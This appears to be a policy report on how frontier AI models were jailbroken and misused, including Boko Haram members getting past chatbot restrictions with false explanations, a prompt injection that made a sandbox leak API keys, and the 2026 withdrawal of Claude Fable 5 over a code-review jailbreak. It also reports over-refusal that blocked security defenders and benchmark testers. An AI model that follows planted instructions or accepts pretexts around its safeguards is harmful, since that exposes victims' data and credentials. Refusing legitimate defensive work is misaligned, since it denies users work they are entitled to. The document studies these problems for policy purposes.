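These are serious attacks, but Anthropic's accounts of them don't explain how the attackers got Claude to help. They may have used jailbreaks, but they may also have made requests that the safeguards weren't designed to block, since much of an attack is ordinary programming and data handling. The claim about Russian cybercriminals is therefore plausible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. How the attackers got help matters for legislation, because a rule against models that people can jailbreak would do nothing about a model that helps attackers without a jailbreak.

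Other attackers in the same period avoided account checks by using someone else's account. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys (the credentials that let a customer's software use a model) and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group used a victim's stolen key for about three weeks. Banning the attacker's own account does little in such cases, and the developer can't simply ban the key's owner, who is a legitimate customer and a victim. The weakness was in the customers' security, so penalizing the developer would be hard to justify unless it had ignored obvious signs of theft.

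### Boko Haram

The evidence about Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria, consists of recollections. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They told her that both main factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan tactics, repair weapons and design explosives.

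ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that Islamic State operatives began training one of the factions around 2023, and that the training included ways around the platforms' restrictions. Factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people. One commander described the restrictions as manageable, because a simple false explanation often got past them, and operatives refused by one chatbot tried another. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that interviewees used multiple accounts. Many of their questions, such as those about vehicle repair and logistics, wouldn't have triggered a safeguard.

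The former fighters believed the advice worked. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* quotes a former commander who said AI had told them which chemicals would make an explosion "heavier", and another ex-member who said they had used AI to learn how to jump defensive trenches on motorcycles. The fighters also practised repeatedly before the jump worked, so it is impossible to say how much the chatbot helped. Interviews can show that the group valued AI and got past some safeguards, but not how many people died as a result.

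The case came to light through a researcher who had gained former members' trust. The study appeared in July 2026, but the AI use it describes was mainly from 2024. The companies say that their safeguards have improved significantly since then. ASIS International is sceptical and cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which models refused only 57 percent of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. That figure alone doesn't show how useful the other answers were, but it suggests that developers haven't solved the problems described in the interviews.

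### Prompt injection against paying customers

GTG-50020, the criminal who had attacked hotel-booking platforms, later targeted companies that build products on AI models. One company ran an automated sandbox, an isolated environment for evaluating AI. The attacker planted malicious instructions in the sandbox that caused it to reveal its credentials, including the company's working API keys for several model providers. The attacker then used those keys to keep attacking that company and others.

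The attacker used the same infrastructure to try similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Anthropic says the goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and that every attempt to do so failed. Several other attackers used prompt injection to steal keys from "wrapper" services, which resell or repackage access to models. In all these cases, the direct victims were businesses that paid for AI and lost credentials that an attacker could use at their expense. Anthropic gives no total for the losses.

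The account also doesn't identify which company's model the attacker fooled in the sandbox, so it is unclear which developer a regulator would have penalised. The vendor's design also contributed, because it left live keys where the model could access them. If the vendor had planned for David C's worst case, it would not have done this, and the same injection would have yielded much less.

Developers report progress on prompt injection but don't claim to have solved it. In a December 2025 description of its work on the Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved and compared it to scams on the web. Opus 5's later clean result in Anthropic's browser tests is much better than what developers could report a year earlier. However, the sandbox was a customer's own system, and a model that does well in a browser test may still be exposed when someone connects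 it to valuable credentials. Anthropic now advises customers to protect AI keys and the software around a model as carefully as any other production credentials.

### Would another model have done as well?

If the attacker in the Mexican case could have breached three of the nine agencies with a downloadable model, the uplift from jailbreaking Claude would be the other six breaches. The figure of three is invented, and no one has published a real estimate.

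There is good evidence that attackers can switch models. The Mexican attacker used two companies' models, and Boko Haram's teams used six chatbots, including DeepSeek, whose developer also publishes downloadable models. Anthropic found a China-based military researcher running a self-hosted model alongside Claude. The operators of an illicit platform for life scientists built a feature that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the operators in May 2026, but they were back within days.

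Attackers nevertheless go to considerable trouble to use the leading closed models. They buy stolen keys, route traffic through foreign servers and keep arguing with a model that has refused them. Most would presumably use a free download if it were just as good. But a stolen key also provides free computing and makes the attack look like someone else's activity, so attackers might want one even if the model behind it were nothing special.

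In the two big hacking cases, the attackers could probably have done some of the damage without a frontier model, but more slowly. GTG-1002 was a well-resourced group using mostly open-source tools, and could probably have hired more people. The attacker in the Mexican case seems to have depended more on AI. One person would have struggled to write and adapt that many tools in ten weeks, even though each technique was public. Neither Gambit's published findings nor Dragos's show whether a downloadable model of the time could have done the work instead.

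One biology case offers more direct evidence that safeguards reduce uplift. A researcher outside the US spent weeks using Claude to plan work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have. The safeguards didn't stop the project, but they seem to have limited how much Claude helped. However, Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, and the researcher may also have used other developers' models.

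A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work in biology. It split 153 participants into a group that could use models from mid-2025 and a group that could use only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group. If the groups were nearly equal in size, about four people completed the sequence with models and five without.

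The result is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. There were so few successes that a rough 95 percent interval for the effect of having a model runs from about nine percentage points worse to six points better, and a six-point gain would nearly double the success rate of the group without models.

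The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that the evidence no longer supports that assurance for its current models. Nobody has run a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The trial also tested novices, while all five of Anthropic's published biology cases involved working scientists. In one, a user had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the proposal focused on weakening the virus. Even if a model adds little for a novice, as the trial suggests, it could save an expert a lot of time.

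### What developers' reports leave unknown

The confirmed harm from jailbreaks so far is mostly stolen data. Jailbreaks may also have contributed to deaths in Nigeria, but the interviews can't establish that. None of the accounts of GTG-1002, the Mexican breaches or Boko Haram quantifies how much the jailbreaks added to the damage, so a legislator who wants to scale a fine to the harm done would have very little evidence to use.

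The true total could be much larger. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber abuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them, some 560, used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). These figures cover only the accounts that Anthropic caught. Nobody outside the company can tell what share of the abusers that is, and Anthropic itself would have to guess.

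Some activity is hidden even from the developer. The illicit platform for life scientists reached Claude through a service that retained no data, so the developer could not see the content of its requests. A developer also cannot see what happens in an attack outside the model, so it may not learn whether malware it saw someone write worked, or who later bought a stolen database it saw.

The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so they can't be used to calculate how often safeguards fail. It reports no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone copied a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Their stronger safeguards may explain this, but attackers also had little opportunity to misuse Fable 5 before the reporting period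 ended in August, because it was released only in June 2026 and was then withdrawn for a time.

Claude features in nearly all of these cases, more likely because Anthropic publishes detailed accounts of misuse that researchers can cite than because Claude is the least secure model. If a regulator set fines by counting disclosed incidents, Anthropic would pay the most and other developers would have a reason to disclose less. To judge how well safeguards work, a regulator would need the same figures from every developer, including the number of confirmed bypasses, how long each went unnoticed, and whether the developer or an outsider discovered it.

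## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement that forced Anthropic to take two models offline because of a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time Washington had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Anthropic was not fined, but in practice it lost a product because of a flaw in its safeguards. Neither the government nor Anthropic has named a victim of the jailbreak.

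### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

People close to Anthropic said the government knew the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites one who said that the company had notified officials several times and that they had not objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that another told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

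Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the new model and found that asking it to repair code also revealed the code's flaws. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

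Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off by about 10 p.m., less than four days after Fable 5 became public.

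Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in the United States or abroad. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to give access to a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, but not to the engineer's American colleague.

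Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationalities. It already blocked access from China, but a user's location does not reveal their nationality. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking it, so every unverified user was a legal risk. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that such controls could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

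### From impasse to return

Anthropic's senior technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan report that by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint way of judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

The government made its first concession on 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. In a second letter, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. That makes sense if the government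 was mainly concerned about who could use the models, since Anthropic knew exactly who had Mythos 5.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic tried to reproduce the Amazon results with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says every model it tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest. By this measure, the jailbreak gave attackers no ability they couldn't already get from weaker models.

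The company ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request, gives some independent support in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with published vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. It isn't surprising that weaker models could find these flaws. Mayer Brown repeats press reports that the technique gave access to Fable 5's ability to find previously unknown vulnerabilities, but these reports go well beyond what she describes.

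Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but its comparison relied on easy test material. Tests on flaws that Haiku can find do not show whether the technique would also have worked on harder code, where only Fable 5 could succeed. Finding out would require trying it on unfamiliar, well-defended software and comparing Fable 5's results with those of weaker models, and Anthropic describes no such trial.

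CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards before and after the repair. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". This judgement was relayed by the company whose safeguards were tested, and it covers the safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't settle how dangerous the Amazon technique was. It is still awkward for the administration, because the Commerce Department's own testers apparently thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted its order.

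Moussouris argues that the finding was hardly a flaw. Defenders have to find a vulnerability, fix it and check that the fix works, and a model cannot fix a vulnerability it has not found. She concludes that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model less useful for defence. Attackers would lose little, because other models, including foreign ones that American export controls cannot reach, would still do the same work.

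She goes too far when she also denies that the researchers bypassed a guardrail. Fable 5 had refused when they asked directly for a security review, and Anthropic accepts that the technique unlocked something its safeguards were set to block. The technique was a jailbreak, though a narrow one that reached only into Anthropic's safety margin.

Her argument about defenders is stronger, but it doesn't show that every member of the public needs this ability from the most capable model. A developer can reserve it for vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but most people who fix software haven't been vetted by anyone.

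Moussouris helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quoted, that Anthropic was not paying her.

About 100 security professionals, including staff at Nvidia, Adobe, Google and Sophos, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it. The signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that it was dangerous to take them from defenders while Chinese models were improving. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon paper. The letter is therefore good evidence of what security professionals could already do with other models, but weaker evidence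 about the technique.

### What the administration wanted

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and previously led White House AI policy, gave the administration's case on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos-level hacking abilities. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass which lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

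Anthropic's account makes such an offer seem unlikely. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Company sources describe a sudden deadline and no explanation. The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic told officials that the technique was simple, worked on other models and revealed no fault in its safeguards. An official who wanted the model offline could easily have taken this as a refusal, and the company could equally have felt that 90 minutes gave it no real chance to fix anything.

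A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic showed a "lack of seriousness" and would have avoided the order if it had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the report. The Decoder reported that officials were also annoyed that Anthropic had released Fable 5 before a new government clearinghouse was ready. In an executive order on 2 June, President Trump had called for government involvement in releases, but the arrangement was voluntary.

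What officials wanted Anthropic to build is less clear. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass. If that was the demand, the government was penalising Anthropic for a weakness that every released model shares. But Sacks said the issue should be "easily resolved" once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, which suggests a much smaller task. The government eventually accepted a fix that blocks one technique most of the time, so either officials dropped the larger demand or the press accounts overstated it.

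The jailbreak may not have been the main reason for the order. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos, although Anthropic said officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Trust had also suffered over the Glasswing programme. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic says it quickly cut off the company's access when asked. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

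If the real worry was foreign access to Mythos, repairing Fable 5's classifier would do little to prevent it. A rule that penalises developers for insecure models would also be the wrong remedy, because the weakness would lie in how the developer chose its customers.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for this letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

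Both depend on treating the use of a model as an export. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives text, and the model's parameters never leave the servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

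Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the government could respond by pointing to distillation, in which a foreign company asks a model enough questions to train a copy of its abilities. If people can extract the technology through answers, giving them access begins to look like transferring it. But export rules do not treat compiled software as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code, so the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough before.

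Rozenshtein also offers the theory that some answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology. This would support a rule against dangerous answers much better than a ban on all foreign use, which would also cover a French user asking for a recipe. To justify the wider ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, a point the government and Anthropic disputed.

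The order's breadth is another weakness. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order covered all foreign nationals, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

Legal commentators differ on how serious a problem this is for the government. Rozenshtein considered the authority plausible, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

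### Evidence, proportion and the chance to answer

Lutnick's letter did not describe the jailbreak, although a company facing a penalty would normally expect to see the evidence against it. Anthropic had to infer the government's concern from a report it had reviewed. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would enable.

Congress learned only a little more at a House hearing in July. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department and named CAISI. He also confirmed that no other agency had carried out a review, and said the law did not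 require one. If CAISI did assess the risk before 12 June, its findings would be the most important evidence in the case. The only CAISI conclusion that Anthropic has relayed favours the company.

Amazon tested the model after its release on Tuesday, so Anthropic had at most three days between hearing of the flaw and receiving the order. A dangerous flaw might well justify a deadline much shorter than the month Clymer and colleagues allow, but this jailbreak was narrow. Ninety minutes is too short even to retrain a classifier and test the result, so the most Anthropic could have done in that time was switch something off.

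Officials had a reasonable case for acting first and arguing later, because they could reverse an interruption but could not recover stolen data. They also could not know on a Friday afternoon how far the technique might extend. An administration official told Axios that models at Mythos level needed to pass through the government so that it could harden its own defences. A few days' pause for urgent testing would have fitted that reasoning.

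The order was much broader than the risk it was meant to contain. It cut off harmless uses such as translation and legal drafting along with hacking. It also cut off Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards blocked, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 gave no reason to stop them. The government could have asked Anthropic to block a wider range of coding requests for a week while both sides tested the jailbreak technique. That would have annoyed programmers but left everyone else's access unchanged.

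Other models faced no such order, even though several could apparently do the same thing. The administration official said this was because those models did not exceed the bar Mythos had set. That position is coherent if the concern is the model's underlying capability, but it means a developer with a stronger model and better safeguards can face a harsher penalty than one with a weaker model and careless safeguards.

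Politics makes it harder to judge whether the government acted fairly. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Sacks insisted that the export order was unrelated to this dispute, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to blacklist the company. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's decision to consult Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", might have contributed to the order. Regulators should want developers to seek outside opinions on reported flaws.

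In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made a similar argument in an essay days earlier. The company complained that this order met none of those conditions, and argued that no developer could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall.

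### Who paid for the shutdown

The withdrawal harmed Anthropic, among others. The company lost its two newest products soon after investors had valued it at $965 billion, and after it had filed to list its shares. Herrera and Nolan describe the controls as an existential threat to the company. Anthropic also had to work on a repair while many of its staff could not lawfully use the models.

Unlike a fine, the suspension cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) explains that many contracts did not provide for a suspension of 18 days. Service credits usually cover short outages, and only much longer ones might allow a customer to terminate, so businesses that depended on Fable 5 may have had no useful remedy. The Glasswing partners, who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems, also lost access to it for two weeks or more.

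The order may also discourage people from reporting flaws. Amazon had told Anthropic about the problem, as a responsible researcher would, but a remark to officials then helped to take down a product in which Amazon had invested billions. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", according to Herrera and Nolan. Other companies may now hesitate to mention a jailbreak in a partner's model and be keener to mention one in a rival's. Axios does not name the other companies that called the White House, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them competed with Anthropic.

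### What the government got

The main technical gain was the new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company says that when the technique does get through, the answer may lack the detail an attacker would need. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The repair therefore does little to protect anyone from the flaws in the Amazon paper, because the system sends the request on to Opus 4.8. The repair would matter for harder targets, where Fable 5 might succeed and Opus 4.8 fail, but nobody has shown that the original technique worked on those.

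The repair caused more false positives for programmers, though Anthropic's announcement does not say how many. Fable 5 was already cautious at launch. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent testers who couldn't fully evaluate it then because the system refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Her prediction that a repair would hurt defence was at least partly right, even though Anthropic blocked the technique.

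Anthropic also made four commitments when the controls ended:

- Give designated government partners earlier access to significantly more capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help test them before release.
- Tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards for independent testing, and take part in the new clearinghouse.
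- Set up teams for joint research on AI security and provide computing power for government tests.
- Work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. Anthropic is separately drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

Some of this expanded existing work, since Anthropic had been cooperating with the government on testing for nearly two years. Early access to the safeguards as well as the model could still be valuable, because officials could raise concerns about a weakness before millions of people relied on the product.

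Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three broader promises by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic could therefore patch a jailbreak promptly and still not know whether it had met the government's standard.

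The formal reason for lifting the controls was different again. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong users. A classifier that blocks one kind of coding request has little bearing on who uses the models. The commitments on monitoring and information sharing are more relevant, but Lutnick did not explain how much each had reduced the risk.

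Personal relations probably also helped. Lutnick addressed the letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, instead of Amodei, and Brown had spoken several times with Lutnick and the national cyber director. By September Lutnick was saying "We trust Anthropic" and "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). The June order had removed Fable 5 from the market over an indirect way of searching source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5.1, released that same month, openly allows.

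### How other developers released their models

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had already shown officials what the model could do and told them who the partners were. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future models.

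The Fable 5 order may not have caused this. Trump's executive order of 2 June had already proposed that developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release and choose trusted partners for early use, and OpenAI referred to that order in its announcement. But OpenAI also had a strong reason to agree, because a competitor had just lost its best models for two weeks.

The executive order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, but a developer with a model at Mythos level now has to consider what might happen if it declines to cooperate. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". Kessler came close to confirming this at the July hearing, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination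 of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules for frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

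## Who finds and patches jailbreaks, and what governments can patch

The White House learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak because Amazon's chief executive mentioned it on a call about something else. Software companies handle reports of flaws in a more orderly way. A researcher tells the company, or goes through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has done this work since 1988. Someone grades the flaw, the company writes a patch, someone checks the patch, and the researcher publishes after an embargo of a few months. A jailbreak has to go through the same steps, and at present it can stall at any of them.

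### Reporting a jailbreak

A researcher who finds a jailbreak has to work out whom to tell. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws in *FLARE-AI* (2026), run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they consulted did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, or which channel covered which flaw. Someone whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately, on different forms.

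OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic says its programme is partly meant to offer "one central legitimate channel" for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a researcher must first be accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit to grading against a scale that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic's confidentiality terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed, and OpenAI's cover all findings and communications. Neither company's terms clearly allow a researcher to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

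Some secrecy is reasonable, because a working jailbreak for weapons questions is dangerous until the developer fixes it. After that, a permanent secrecy agreement mainly protects the developer's reputation. A researcher who refuses to sign can stay silent, try to reach someone inside the company, or post the jailbreak online. Testing a model for harmful answers also breaks most developers' usage policies, so even a careful researcher may worry about admitting to it.

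Other developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) accept reports of ordinary security flaws, such as one that exposes another user's account. For jailbreaks, Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products, which let a user mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the technique that produced it. The user gets no acknowledgement.

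In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address SpaceXAI provides, attaching screenshots of several harmful answers. One showed redacted step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is his own account, and the company could have fixed the flaw without answering him, but its safeguards were still weak nine months later.

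In July 2026 FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, attacked four leading models with combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It counted an attack as universal if the attack worked on over three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, at about $58 to find one, and 249 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278. FAR.AI found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. This appears to be the research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited without naming the models.

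Both models that broke came from companies whose disclosure programmes exclude jailbreaks, while both that held came from companies that pay for jailbreak reports. Four models are too few to show that better reporting made the difference, and a company that spends heavily on safeguards is probably also more willing to hear about their failures. FAR.AI describes its attacks as basic, and UK AISI's experts broke GPT-5.6 within hours using better ones.

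After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model. Anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also report it to other affected companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports made this way, and the channel doesn't cover biology or chemistry, where the old terms still applied when Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August.

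The main public developments since then have been in measuring and grading. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a common scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. In December Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of model safety with 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chip-maker Nvidia. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself and controls what it publishes, although it also sells private testing to AI developers. Neither the scale nor the tracker provides a way for researchers to report jailbreaks.

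### Grading a jailbreak

Once a report arrives, someone has to decide how serious it is. Security staff rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic took as a model for jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026. It runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score four criteria:

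- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Answers that greatly speed up an expert's work score highest. The score falls if only an expert could tell the good answers from the bad.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation depends on how much effort, and how much skill with language models, an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
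- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential gets zero.

Graders add up the scores to get a level. They can raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it. If capability gain is zero, they stop there and record CJS-0.

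The Forum's version 1.0 is the most recent form of the idea. Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. Each criterion runs from zero to three. A jailbreak gets three for scope if it works in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without being redesigned. It gets zero for ease of discovery if finding it took privileged access or a lot of computing power, so some of the jailbreaks that UK AISI found with inside information might score zero on that criterion. The Forum is collecting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale until then.

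CNAS proposed its own criteria in June. They cover most of the same ground:

| What graders measure | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, compared with what is already available | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests or tasks | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| Effort needed to mount an attack | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | Partly under diffusion |
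| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Single answers or long agentic tasks | No separate criterion | No separate criterion | Depth |

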